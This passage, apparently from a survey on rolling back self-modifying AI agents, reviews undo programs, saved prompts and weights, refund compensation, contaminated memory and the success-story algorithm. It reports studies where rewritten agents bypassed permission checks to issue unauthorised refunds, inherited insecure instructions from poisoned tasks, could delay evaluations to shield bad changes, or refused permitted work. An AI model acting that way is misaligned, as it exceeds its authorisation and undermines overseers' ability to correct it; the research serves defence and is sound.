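For 143 changes, the model had been trying to write an undo with operations that apparently could not express it. No feedback can help a model restore a component's position if the language has no operation for positions. For the other 48, the basic language was sufficient, but the feedback identified only the affected surfaces, not the incorrect entries. Sah and colleagues tested these two bottlenecks by varying the language and the feedback separately. The more exact feedback listed each entry that still differed from the earlier state and the order in which the change's effects had occurred.

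| Feedback | Recovery language | Recovered, of the 48 that the basic language can undo | Recovered, of the 143 that need the extended language |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Basic | 0 | 0 |
| Exact | Basic | 38 | 0 |
| General | Extended | 38 | 142 |
| Exact | Extended | 34 | 133 |

With the basic language, exact feedback raised recoveries among the 48 from 0 to 38 but made no difference to the 143. With the extended language and general feedback, the model recovered 180 of the 197.

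The two bottlenecks are less separate than this account suggests. The extended language also raised recoveries among the 48 from 0 to 38 without exact feedback, even though the basic language already had the operations they needed. The experiment does not explain why. Exact feedback lowered the model's success in the extended language from 142 to 133 of the 143. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, did not show this decline on a subset of the tasks, so a company would have to test how much detail its model can use.

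The second model also did much worse overall. Of 48 failures that needed the extended language, it recovered 18 with general feedback and 21 with exact feedback. A language with the right operations makes an undo possible, but the model still has to write the undo correctly.

In these experiments, the feedback also summarized how well each attempt had done on the hidden states, which made the hidden states a less independent test. Sah and colleagues therefore ran a further 300 tasks with 100 hidden states and revealed nothing about them. When they checked recovery programs on only 2 visible states, 179 passed, but 30 of those failed the hidden test. With 20 visible states, 105 passed, and none of those failed the hidden test. Using more varied states also helped. Of the programs that passed on 10 similar states, 12% failed the hidden test, compared with 6% of those that passed on 10 varied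 states.

Strict testing also rejects some good undo programs. With 20 visible states, the checker rejected 47 programs that met the hidden standard. An undo program that works from 96% of starting states has only a 0.96²⁰ ≈ 44% chance of passing all 20 tests. The company can accept this loss if the rejected changes offer small gains and a failed recovery would be expensive.

### Undeclared effects and simpler backups

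A recovery test that checks only the declared surfaces would miss a change's other effects. If the customer-service agent declares that a change affects the timeout, but the change also registers a listener, an undo that restores only the timeout would appear complete. Sah and colleagues prevent this by comparing the whole modelled state before and after the change and by tracing the operations it carries out. The gate rejects the change if it affects anything undeclared. After the undo, every undeclared surface must also match its earlier contents exactly.

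They tested the check on 300 changes whose declarations they had deliberately made incomplete. It detected the missing effect in all 300 and raised no false alarms on 300 complete declarations.

But the check covers only state that the simulated harness represents, not outside services or processes that the harness does not manage. If the customer-service agent kept its notes in another company's database, the recovered state could match perfectly while the notes stayed as version B had left them. The checker also tests only the final state, so a recovery program that switched off the login check for a few seconds while it rebuilt the chain would pass.

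If the harness can copy the affected state directly, the company may not need a model to write an undo. Sah and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of backup on the 300 further tasks. Each task involved two successive changes, and the aim was to undo the first and keep the second. For example, the company might want to reverse Monday's change to the timeout but keep the gift-card tool it added on Tuesday.

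| Method | Later change affected a different surface | Later change affected the same surface |
|---|---|---|
| Backup of the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Backup of only what the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Recovery program written by the model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring the whole harness always failed because it erased the later change. The limited backup did better than the model's recovery programs, and there was no task on which only the recovery program succeeded. Sah and colleagues intend their method for state that a harness cannot simply copy and write back, but they have not shown that it works better for such state. The customer-service company should therefore save the old values wherever it can.

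Both selective methods did much worse when the later change affected the same surface. If Monday's change put a rate limiter at the front of the chain and Tuesday's added a translator at the end, restoring Monday's saved chain would remove the translator. A safe undo should at least detect such a conflict. In Eisenach and colleagues' formal model of a file edit, the undo specifies the expected contents and stops if the actual contents differ. If someone had since raised the timeout from 60 to 90, this undo would stop instead of replacing the 90 with 30, and a person could decide which value was right.

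### A saved prompt compared with a rewritten one

Sah and colleagues tested recovery by comparing stored state and did not measure how the restored agent behaves. Wang and Qi measured behaviour on the same airline tasks they had used to test evaluators. They define three quantities for making a change and then undoing it.

Re-approval is 0 if the company can undo the change without a new decision by the evaluator, and 1 if it cannot. If the company has kept the old prompt, it can restore that prompt directly. Otherwise, someone has to write a new prompt that tries to reproduce the old behaviour. That prompt is a new candidate, so it has to pass the same gate that accepted the bad change.

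Restoration fidelity is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after an attempted restoration as they had before the change. Suppose an agent solved 12 of 20 tasks before the change. After the attempted restoration, it again solves 12, but it fails one task it used to solve and solves one it used to fail. The score is the same, but two outcomes differ, so the fidelity is 18/20 = 0.90.

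Blast radius is the share of test tasks whose outcome changed while the new version was in use, before anyone restored the earlier version.

If an unchanged agent solves a task half the time, two attempts have the same outcome only half the time. Wang and Qi therefore compared separate runs of the unchanged agent to find the noise floor, the result to expect when nothing has changed. In these comparisons, fidelity was 0.95 on the 20 test tasks and blast radius was 0.08 on all 50 tasks.

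They then changed the prompt and undid the change in two ways. In one condition, they restored a saved copy. In the other, they hid the old prompt and asked the system that writes changes to produce an undo, which it did three times.

| Undo | Restoration fidelity | Noise floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved copy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| First rewritten prompt | 0.75 | 0.98 | −0.23 |
| Second rewritten prompt | 0.83 | 0.98 | −0.15 |
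| Third rewritten prompt | 0.90 | 0.98 | −0.08 |

The saved copy restored the original behaviour to within the noise, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.04 to +0.04. This was expected because the restored prompt was identical to the old one, so the result mainly confirms that the measurement works. The rewritten prompts averaged 0.16 below the noise floor, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.27 below.

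This is good evidence that these three prompts did not bring back the old behaviour, but weaker evidence about rewritten undos in general. The three prompts were close variants of one another. Wang and Qi tested them on the 30 training tasks, with fewer runs per task than they used for the saved copy. The gate rejected all three, so the figures show what would have happened if the company had installed them.

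Low fidelity does not necessarily mean the agent got worse. The rewritten prompts solved between 52% and 57% of the training tasks, compared with 62% for the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. A rewritten prompt could even be better than the original, but the company would then have a new version to evaluate, because the test results for version A would not apply to it.

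Wang and Qi measured the blast radius of three prompt changes that the gate had accepted. The changes altered the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of the 50 tasks, an average of 17% after subtracting the 8% noise floor, with an interval from 8% to 27%. Across the three changes, 20 tasks went from success to failure and 18 went from failure to success, so the average score barely moved. A company that monitored only the score would have missed nearly all of these differences in outcome.

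Blast radius counts new successes as well as new failures, so it does not measure harm. It also counts every task equally, whether the agent gave a slightly late answer or refunded the wrong customer. Restoring the old prompt affects only later requests and does not undo the outcomes that customers have already received.

### When a change may run without a person's approval

Wang and Qi use these measurements to set a rule for when a change may go live without human approval. The company must have kept the old version, so that re-approval is 0, and must have measured the evaluator's strength (its agreement with a trusted reference) and found it high enough. If the company lacks either, the platform refuses to decide and records what is missing. A rejection, by contrast, means that the evaluator found the candidate worse.

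The argument for requiring both a strong evaluator and a saved earlier version is that each prevents a failure the other does not. Even a strong evaluator sometimes accepts a bad change, and without the old version the company may be unable to reverse it. A saved version limits how long a mistake lasts, but with a useless evaluator the agent would keep moving between versions that are no better, and customers would encounter each mistake before anyone reversed it.

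The evidence is stronger for keeping the old version than for any particular requirement on the evaluator. The judge that gave the same score to very different training sets shows why a company should measure an evaluator before relying on it. But the experiment on whether weaker evaluators choose worse changes was inconclusive and did not establish a minimum evaluator strength. Choices started to get worse below a strength of 0.41 when the gate used 60 runs per candidate, 0.56 with 30 runs and 0.49 with 15. Wang and Qi conclude that each platform has to set its own minimum, based on how much harm a bad change would do.

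A measured strength can also be too uncertain to use. If the company required a strength of at least 0.50, the language-model judge from the airline experiment would pass with its estimate of 0.70, although the interval starts at 0.36. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed the minimum would be safer. Under the rule, the strength counts as unmeasured after a change to the judge's model or settings.

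Keeping the old version also doesn't guarantee that the company can restore it. The company might have the old definition of its refund tool on file, but other parts of the harness may now depend on the new one. Sah and colleagues found recovery failures with tools and chains, which suggests that the company should practise restoring the old version from several starting states, on a copy of the agent, before the change goes live.

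The rule also doesn't limit how much a change can affect. A prompt change that alters a quarter of all outcomes can run unattended if the old prompt is on file and the evaluator is strong enough. Eisenach and colleagues' harness handles an agent's individual actions differently. By default, it lets an action proceed without review if it can undo the action or if a person has limited the action's reach in advance. The customer-service company could similarly limit a new version's reach, for example by giving it only a small share of requests at first, which would reduce the damage from a mistake the evaluator had missed.

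### Restoring a model's weights

Wang and Qi tested their rule only on changes to prompts and extend it to tools, skills and weights by definition. On their platform, retraining produces an adapter, a set of additional weights that modifies the model, and the platform keeps the previous adapter. A weight update therefore also has a re-approval of 0, but a person must still approve it because the kind of judge that evaluates it failed without any visible sign.

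If the company has saved the old weights, restoring them should work for the same reason as restoring a saved prompt. The system in *Pioneer Agent* (2026) repeatedly retrains small models and rolls back this way. In one case it added 17 training examples to correct the last two failures on a benchmark, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. It then restored the earlier model instead of adding more examples to compensate.

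Restoring one model may not be enough if the company has built others from it. If someone has merged a faulty adapter into two later models, switching back to the old adapter leaves the fault in both. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore measures how complete a rollback is across all the affected descendants the company has discovered, not just the first model found to be faulty. The measure excludes undiscovered descendants, so a rollback can appear complete when it is not.

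Without a saved copy, the company would have to reconstruct the old weights or retrain the model until it behaved as before. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) studied a related repair in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. In a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model, they replaced eight rows of one matrix with random noise, after which the copy solved almost no problems. They then told the undamaged model that some of the copy's values were corrupted, but not which ones, and asked it to repair the copy. The undamaged model could run the copy and read the copy's weights, but could not read its own.

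The model found the damaged matrix and wrote new values into it without training. On mathematics problems, the damaged copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33%, while the undamaged model scored 57% on other problems from the same collection. On image tasks not used in the repair, the copy regained 83% of the original accuracy. The repair restored much of the behaviour, but not the original values or all of the accuracy.

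Undoing ordinary training would be a different problem, because training can make small changes throughout a model. The noise in the experiment affected only eight rows of the matrix and was 200 times as large as the matrix's normal variation. Three smaller models from the same family also failed to repair damaged copies of themselves. The customer-service company should therefore save the old weights before it retrains a model, even if it expects the new version to be better.

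## Effects that restoring the agent does not undo

Suppose the company restores version A exactly after version B has been in service for a week. During that week, B refunded the wrong orders, promised unapproved refunds, and booked courier collections. It also saved notes and skills, and the agent built version C from B. After restoring A, the company still has to deal with B's actions, the records they created in other systems, and the material that later versions inherited from B.

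### Reversing a refund

Restoring a saved file does not return money that has left the company's account. The company needs a second action to counteract the payment. This idea comes from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, which splits a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with a compensating transaction. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order.

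Suppose version B refunded $80 for an order that the customer had never returned. It marked the order as returned, sent the money and emailed a confirmation. The company compensates in the opposite order:

| Action by version B | Compensation | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed a confirmation | Email a correction | The customer has read the first email and may have acted on it |
| Sent $80 | Ask for the $80 back | A bank fee, or the whole $80 if the customer refuses |
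| Marked the order as returned | Mark it as delivered | Stock reports that already used the wrong status |

Unlike restoring a setting, which brings back the old value as if nothing had happened, compensation adds to the history. Even if the customer repays the $80, the bank statement still shows two payments, and the customer knows that the company made a mistake.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state between tasks. One of them, SagaLLM by Chang and Geng, applies sagas to plans that several language-model agents carry out together. Ding and colleagues point out that such designs assume every step has a compensation and that the system can reconstruct the original state. Neither assumption holds if version B told a customer's employer about a disputed order.

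The company also has to find the actions that need compensation. If B issued 300 refunds in its week of service, 40 of them because of a bad note in its memory, staff would have to check all 300 unless they had further records. Ding and colleagues therefore want every action to carry a reference to the records that justified it. The company could then look up the bad note and get a list of the 40 refunds.

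State held by other systems is often easier to correct than a payment. The courier's software, for example, has a command for cancelling a collection. But the company does not control that software, and the driver may already be on the way. The agent may also have lost permission to cancel if its access to the courier's system lasted only a day. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether an agent can reverse an action after the permission behind it has lapsed.

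Restoring an agent can also create new effects. If the agent crashes just after sending a refund, and the company restores a copy saved just before the refund, the restored agent may send it again. Payment systems can recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but a language model may compose a slightly different request the second time, which the system then treats as new. To prevent this, Ding and colleagues describe keeping a record of irreversible actions and reusing the recorded result instead of repeating the action.

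### Possible but no longer valid

Some rollbacks work mechanically but still leave things inconsistent, because someone has relied on what the rollback removes. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem inside a single task. In its example, a scheduling assistant reads three people's calendars and proposes times, then picks one and sends invitations. Later, it is discovered that the assistant read an out-of-date calendar. The software lets the assistant go back and repeat the first step, but the new list of times may not include the one in the invitations.

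DART accepts a point as a place to restart a failed step only if it passes four tests:

1. The system can tell exactly which step failed and for which case, such as one customer's order.
2. The step had reached a point where its results were complete.
3. Restarting there repeats only that step's work.
4. The policy on side effects allows the system to go back past this point.

When a step fails, DART also checks whether any completed later step has used results that the rollback would remove. It restores the most recent point that passes all these checks, or reruns the whole task if there is none.

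Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and fault diagnosis. In the cases where recovery had to preserve finished work, going back to the start of the failed step never succeeded. DART always succeeded, and repeated a median of one or two actions, compared with 16.5 to 29 for a complete rerun. In ordinary cases, DART repeated as many actions as going back to the start of the failed step did. The problem also occurs in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, whose built-in checkpoints failed in the scheduling case but not in the navigation case.

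In a separate check of 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, seven because of side effects and five because later work depended on the step. Yang and colleagues judged none of the 35 unsafe and none of the 12 blocks unnecessary. Even if the 35 were a random sample, the true rate of unsafe rollbacks could still be as high as 8%. People had also written and reviewed the restart points, dependencies and side-effect policies beforehand, and the researchers caused failures only where the system could observe them. Version B's unauthorised promises raised no error, so they would not have triggered DART.

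A complete rerun is unsafe for a task that has already sent a refund, unless the payment system recognises the repeat or the company first compensates for the original. This is an exception to Yang and colleagues' description of a complete rerun as always safe but wasteful.

The same distinction applies to whole versions of an agent. Suppose B told 40 customers that they could return goods within 60 days instead of the usual 30, and saved these promises in its memory. If the company restores A perfectly, together with A's old memory, A will still refuse a return on day 45, because that memory doesn't include the promises customers were entitled to rely on. Before switching, the company should list B's open commitments, such as promises, pending refunds and scheduled calls, and either pass each one on to A or cancel it with the customer. Wu, Li and colleagues found in *Safe to Resume?* (2026)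 that faithfully restored states can also be insecure in combination.

### Preparing the recovery before the change

Lonkar recommends that rollback be a tested procedure instead of an informal instruction to put back the old prompt. For the customer-service agent, a complete recovery package could contain:

- the earlier configuration, including feature flags (switches that turn functions on or off), with the version, format and routing details needed to run it;
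- a snapshot of the memory, if the change will alter it and no conversion can reverse the alteration;
- compensating actions for anything the agent writes to other systems, and a plan for handling the incident.

Testing the package means trying out the compensations as well as the restoration. The company could issue a refund in the payment provider's test environment, reverse it, and then check that the order, the accounts and the customer's messages agree. Lonkar recommends the package as a design but did not test it.

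Lonkar also wants the company to identify irreversible actions before it enables a change. One reason is that the most useful controls, such as having a person approve each payment, work only before the action happens. The other is that a compensation often depends on information that the agent must save when it acts. For example, staff cannot easily reverse a payment without its reference number.

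The right precaution depends on what the new version can do. If the agent only summarises documents, Lonkar considers it enough to send a share of requests to the new version. An agent that changes records may need a person's approval for each action, or a trial in shadow mode, where the new version proposes actions without carrying them out. Shadow mode prevents wrong refunds, but customers never see the new version's replies, so the trial cannot show how they would respond.

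The company could also make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. Suppose B issues 40 refunds a day, 5% of them are wrong, and the company notices after four days. Without a delay, 8 wrong refunds have gone out. If the company holds every refund for two days, only the 4 from the first two days have gone out, and it can cancel the other 4. The drawback is that every customer with a valid claim waits two days longer.

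### Material that later versions inherited

Returning to version A removes B from service, but copies of B's lessons remain elsewhere. Version C started from B's harness. B's notes may have become a skill, the skill may have shaped a weekly summary, and other agents may read that summary.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports an example of this kind of inheritance. An agent adopted an insecure instruction after working on contaminated benchmark tasks, and its successors kept the instruction after further rounds on a clean benchmark. When the agent used only the clean benchmark from the start, the evolved versions wrote secure code on all the held-out tasks. The contaminated tasks were therefore the likely cause of the insecure code, although the researchers ran each benchmark only twice.

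Pu and colleagues add that the harmful instruction did disappear in a run on a benchmark that explicitly penalised the flaw. It may have survived on the clean tasks because insecure code passes them as often as secure code does, so a version without the instruction gains no advantage. To remove a bad habit by further evolution, the company therefore needs tests that the habit causes the agent to fail, and it can write them only if it already knows what the habit is.

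Deleting the source may not be enough either. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which an agent derived harmful skills from contaminated records and kept the skills after the records were deleted. Some of the measures were indirect, so the experiment is better evidence that the skills remained in use than of how much harm they would do. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* concludes more generally that a repair has to trace how one item was derived from another, rather than clean a single storage location.

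*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) shows the same problem within an agent's working state. Deleting a stored record had no measurable effect because its content remained in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and cached results. Deleting all the items derived from the record removed the content, but also destroyed material the agent would have had without the record. Recomputing only what depended on the record gave the same result as a complete reset, while reprocessing 133 tokens instead of 1,235.

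*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) repairs an agent's long-term memory in a similar way. When someone removes or corrects a source, the system first withdraws everything derived from it, so that the agent doesn't act on an outdated summary during the repair. It then restores only items that have passed a check and whose own sources are valid. Ding and colleagues report that this brought agents' exposure to invalid memories close to zero.

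Items with several sources are harder to repair. Suppose the agent wrote a guide to late parcels from 20 conversations, and B made a false promise in one of them. If the company deletes the guide, it loses what the agent learned from the other 19. The method in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) counts the sources of each derived item. If an item has other sources besides the deleted one, the method marks it as outdated instead of deleting it. The company would then have to rebuild the guide from the other 19 conversations, if it still has them.

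An agent might also rebuild a skill that the company has withdrawn. *OBLIVION* (2026) tests whether agents can do this from what a skill leaves behind, such as helper programs, data formats, memory entries and logs of earlier tasks. Deleting only the skill's main file therefore does not show that the agent can no longer use the skill.

Most of these repairs need a record of where each item came from. Ding and colleagues point out that summarisation often destroys this record. If B summarised a thousand conversations in one page without noting its sources, the company cannot tell which sentences came from the bad conversations. It may have to discard the page, and perhaps everything else the agent has derived since B went into service.

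Restoring a backup can also bring back deleted material. If the company deletes a bad note on Tuesday and restores Monday's backup on Wednesday, the note returns, so the company needs a list of deletions to reapply after every restoration. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes cleaning up an agent's connected summaries, indexes, skills, backups and weights as an open problem. Pu and colleagues propose an experiment that would help. Researchers would clean up only the sources in one system and both the sources and their descendants in another, then compare how much harm follows and whether normal service resumes.

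### Measuring a recovery

Only 27 of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey describe a rollback mechanism. That count includes three kinds of rollback: reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a partly finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The third is the rarest. As of June 2026, the researchers had found no work that reported how often agents recovered from corrupted state or what resources recovery required.

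The survey, which covers only part of the literature, also mentions two early attempts at measurement. One found that completing a task and keeping a recoverable memory are separate abilities, and the other measures how long a group of agents takes to detect and correct errors in its reasoning. Yang and colleagues report success rates and costs only for steps that fail visibly, so their results don't cover an agent that has worked from bad notes for a week.

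Database operators plan for recovery using two measures that would also suit agents. The recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent data, measured in time, that an organisation is prepared to lose. The recovery time objective is the longest it is prepared to wait for service to resume. Ding and colleagues propose deliberately corrupting an agent's state, then measuring how much state the recovery loses, what resources it uses and how often it succeeds.

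Suppose the company saves the agent's memory every midnight, finds a fault at 3 p.m. and has the restored agent running by 3:40.

| Quantity | Result for the company |
|---|---|
| State lost | 15 hours of notes |
| Time to recover | 40 minutes from discovery |
| Success rate | 9 of 10 rehearsals (95% interval 55% to almost 100%) |

These figures assume that the latest copy is sound, which is usually fair after a disk failure but not after a self-modification that went wrong. If the bad note entered the agent's memory six days ago, the last sound copy is at least six days old, and saving a copy every hour would barely reduce the loss. Detecting the note earlier would reduce it more, as would a way to remove the note and anything derived from it while keeping the rest.

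The company also has to report effects outside the agent separately, because restored memory can look correct even after the agent has sent a refund twice. In the earlier example, the two-day hold stopped 4 of the 8 wrong refunds. If 3 of the other 4 customers return the money, the company has prevented or reversed 7 refunds and lost one payment, even if its test of the restored agent found every file in order.

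## Choosing when to roll back and to which version

The company restored version A because a new judge and human reviewers both rated version B below it. The company will often have less evidence. For example, the number of resolved requests might fall three weeks after a change, by which time the agent has made several more. The company then has to decide whether the fall justifies a rollback, how many changes to undo, and what to run if none of the saved versions is sound.

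### A stack of past changes

Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, proposed a rule for a program that learns throughout a single life and can never go back in time to repeat a trial. The program keeps a change only while it earns more reward per unit of time since that change than since the start and since each earlier change that it has kept. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, developed this rule into the success-story algorithm. It stores past changes on a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first to come off:

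1. Before the agent changes itself, it saves the old values of whatever it is about to alter.
2. At each evaluation, the algorithm calculates the rate of reward since the newest checkpoint and the rate since the checkpoint below it. If there is none below, it uses the rate since the start.
3. If the rate since the newest checkpoint is higher, the algorithm keeps all the changes on the stack. It adds a new checkpoint with the current time and total reward, and the agent goes back to work.
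4. Otherwise, the algorithm restores the values saved since the newest checkpoint, removes that checkpoint, and repeats the comparison with the next one down.

Suppose an agent makes its first change at time 40, when it has earned a total reward of 16, and its second at time 80, when its total is 40. By time 100, its total is 50.

| Measured since | Reward | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
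| The first change | 50 − 16 = 34 | 60 | 0.567 |
| The second change | 50 − 40 = 10 | 20 | 0.50 |

The rate since the second change is lower than the rate since the first, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It then compares 0.567 with the overall rate of 0.50 and keeps the first change. In general, if R(t) is the total reward at time t and t₁, …, tₖ are the times of the surviving checkpoints, the algorithm ensures that

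R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(tₖ)]/(t − tₖ)

A change passes exactly when the agent has earned reward faster since the change than it did between the previous checkpoint and the change. In the example, the agent earned 24 between times 40 and 80, so its rate after the second change had to exceed 0.60. If the newest change passes, the older ones do too, because each had passed when the algorithm set the next checkpoint and the rate has risen since then. The algorithm can therefore stop at the first change that passes.

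### Credit for later changes

The rate since a change includes all the reward earned after later changes. Suppose the total at time 80 had been 34 instead of 40. The first change would have raised the rate only from 0.40 to 0.45. If the second change then raised it to 0.80, the total at time 100 would again be 50, and the rates since the start, the first change and the second would be 0.50, 0.567 and 0.80. Both changes would be kept, and the first would be credited with a rate of 0.567, although the rate was only 0.45 before the second change.

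Crediting the first change with what followed it is useful if it made the second change possible, for example by giving the agent a better way to write later changes. An acceptance test that compares two versions on today's tasks would miss that benefit. But the algorithm gives the first change the same credit even if the second did not depend on it, because it measures what happened after a change without determining whether the change caused it.

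Schmidhuber and colleagues also count the time the agent spends learning and testing, so a change that improves the agent's work can still fail if it leads to hours of unproductive self-modification. For the customer-service agent, reward could be the number of requests resolved per hour, including the hours it spends rewriting itself.

In the 1994 design, a part of the program that the agent could not modify ran the comparison after almost every instruction. The later design lets the agent influence when evaluations happen, because the benefits of some changes take a long time to appear. According to *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011), the agent learns to extend an evaluation until the reward statistics are reliable. But an agent can also protect a bad change by delaying its evaluation, so a company using this design would want to set a maximum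 delay.

### What the algorithm assumes

The algorithm does not account for chance. Suppose the reward in each unit of time in the example is independently 1 or 0. To beat the earlier rate of 0.60, the agent needs at least 13 rewards in the 20 units after the second change. If that change has no effect and the true rate stays at 0.60, the algorithm still keeps it at this evaluation 42% of the time. If the change raises the true rate to 0.70, the algorithm undoes it 23% of the time. Waiting longer improves the estimate of the rate after the change but not of the rate before it, because the agent cannot collect more data from the earlier period. A change that follows a lucky period therefore has to beat a rate higher than the old version's true rate.

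The comparison also attributes the effects of any change in the environment to the agent's own changes. Suppose the customer-service agent resolves 60 requests an hour, and then a sale brings in harder ones. A rewrite made just before the sale resolves 45 an hour, while the old version would have resolved 40. The algorithm compares 45 with 60 and removes the rewrite, even though it is the better version. Testing both versions on the same requests would avoid this mistake, but it would not measure the long-term effects that the success-story algorithm is meant to measure.

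Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that each evaluation has to generalise from a single experience, the reward since the change, and that the algorithm relies on the provisional assumption that what has seemed useful so far will stay useful. They also warn that the algorithm makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the agent does. If the company is losing customers, the number of resolved requests per hour will fall after every change, and the algorithm may eventually undo them all.

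The stack also forces the algorithm to undo every newer change before it can undo an old one. If Monday's change turns out to be harmful and Tuesday's is valuable, the algorithm cannot remove the first and keep the second, as a selective undo can. It can return only to states that came just before a checkpointed change, and it cannot check whether such a state is still acceptable.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the success-story algorithm on a maze with seven goals, which the agent had to reach in growing sets. A search procedure tried short programs for moving through the maze. Whenever a program reached a goal, a learning rule made its instructions more likely in later searches. This often helped, but after goal 5 the rule had made the search too specialised to find goal 6. As time passed without a reward, the success-story algorithm undid some of the rule's adjustments, and the search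 found goal 6 sooner.

When the agent carried its learning from one set of goals to the next, the whole run took 1.82 million steps with the learning rule alone and 0.87 million when the algorithm could undo the rule's changes. At the end, 63 changes were still in force with the algorithm and 996 without it. These figures use the best of the 95 learning rates the researchers tried for each method. Without the algorithm, high learning rates often failed completely, while with it the agent reached every goal at every rate. This suggests that the algorithm protects well against a learning rule that makes changes too readily, at least in small mazes where a test harms nobody.

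The method tests each change by running it, whereas a Gödel machine requires a proof before making the change. Schmidhuber points out that measuring usefulness this way does not necessarily favour provably optimal changes. Customers would also be exposed to any harmful change during its trial.

The more recent *SEEK* (2026) also judges changes by what follows them, but uses more detailed evidence than a rate of reward. After each attempt at a task, a language model reviews a robot's main program and chooses to keep it, replace it or return to an earlier version. The model's input includes the actions the robot carried out under the versions chosen in the last three reviews, and the errors that occurred. This can help it tell a bad program from a hard task. But the choice depends on the model's judgement, so *SEEK* has no guarantee like the success-story algorithm's rising reward rates.

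### A saved permission that stops being valid

A company can have to undo a change even if it raises the rate of reward. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure that could occur in the customer-service agent as follows. The agent needs permission for each refund. Its first version asks the permission service every time, at a cost of 12 units, and then sends the refund at a cost of 1. A rewritten version saves the first answer and then checks only whether the version number of its access token (the digital pass that grants the permission) has changed, which costs 1 unit. For ten refunds with one token, the cost falls from 130 units to 32. The rewritten version passes every test, because any change to the permission also changes the version number.

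The company then lets managers delegate to the agent their right to issue refunds. If head office withdraws a manager's right, the agent's permission ends too, but the version number of the agent's token stays the same, so the rewritten agent keeps issuing unauthorised refunds. The first version is still correct because it checks permission every time.

The success-story algorithm would probably keep the rewrite, because the agent handles refunds at about a quarter of the cost and unauthorised refunds count as resolved unless someone subtracts reward for them. The company therefore needs a separate test of whether each version obeys the current permission rules.

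Zhang and colleagues ran 72 histories, each a series of rewrites that started from a correct program. In each generation, a language model proposed two changes to lower the cost while obeying all the permission rules. For four generations, every accepted change had to pass the full set of tests. They then added a rule of the kind described above, along with its documentation and new tests. They called a program unsafe if it carried out any unauthorised action, and fully correct if it carried out none and completed all the permitted work.

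Under the new rule, the first version was fully correct in all 72 histories. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the editor, the version in use was unsafe in 22 of 24 histories. The versions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those written by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The researchers added two-thirds of the histories after seeing the results from the first third, but failures were about equally common in both batches.

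The new tests exposed these failures at once. When the editor kept revising the version in use, with the new test results as feedback, it repaired every unsafe version in the next generation. The failures lasted only in systems that used old test results to choose from an archive of earlier programs.

### The version that runs and the version to edit

In each generation, a system with an archive picks one program to run and one for the editor to revise. Zhang and colleagues varied separately whether each program had to pass the current tests or could qualify on its old results.

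| Version to edit must pass current tests | Version in use must pass current tests | Unsafe at the end, of 72 | Fully correct at the end, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22 | 32 |
| Yes | No | 22 | 32 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 72 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 72 |

Checking only the version the editor would start from left all 22 unsafe programs in use. The editor was working from sound code, but the system kept running the old program because its old score was higher. Checking the version in use removed all 22, even when the editor was still revising unsafe code. In the 22 failed histories, the system ran an unsafe program 132 times over the six generations after the new rule, and in 123 of those cases it already had a new proposal that passed the tests.

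Checking before use raised the average number of tests per history from 439 to 541. The programs selected this way still cost 36% less to run than the first versions.

The researchers then repeated the test with parts of existing systems: OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. In 48 histories, the new rule arrived after eight rounds of editing. In 22 of them, old scores kept unsafe programs in use until the run ended at round 100, even though every archive contained a correct program. (The number 22 also appears in the earlier study by coincidence.)

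In one run, a program from round 3 that relied on a saved permission had a stored score of about 0.108, though it would have scored 0 under the new tests. The archive also held correct programs from rounds 9 and 13, but their stored scores were lower, so the system selected the round-3 program for the rest of the run. When the researchers refreshed the stored scores, the system switched to the round-13 program before the editor made any further changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids this problem by erasing scores that depend on a replaced evaluator.

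All 22 failures occurred with GPT-5.6 Sol as editor. On another task, built on the widely used permission library Casbin, old scores kept unsafe programs in use in 12 of 24 histories, and the failures came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Which editor causes the problem seems to depend on the task.

### Failures that current tests still missed

A version can pass the current tests and still fail on cases they don't cover. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote further sequences of requests that combined several tokens, longer chains of delegated permission and interleaved actions, and did not use them for editing or selection. The table compares the same 48 histories after 60 rounds of editing, with and without refreshed scores.

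| Scores used to select | Unsafe, current tests | Unsafe, new combinations | Fully correct, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 | 3 | 43 |

Refreshing the scores prevented most but not all of the failures. One of the three remaining programs saved a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number. The saved answer for request B then looked current, so the program acted on it without permission. A test with one request at a time cannot find this fault.

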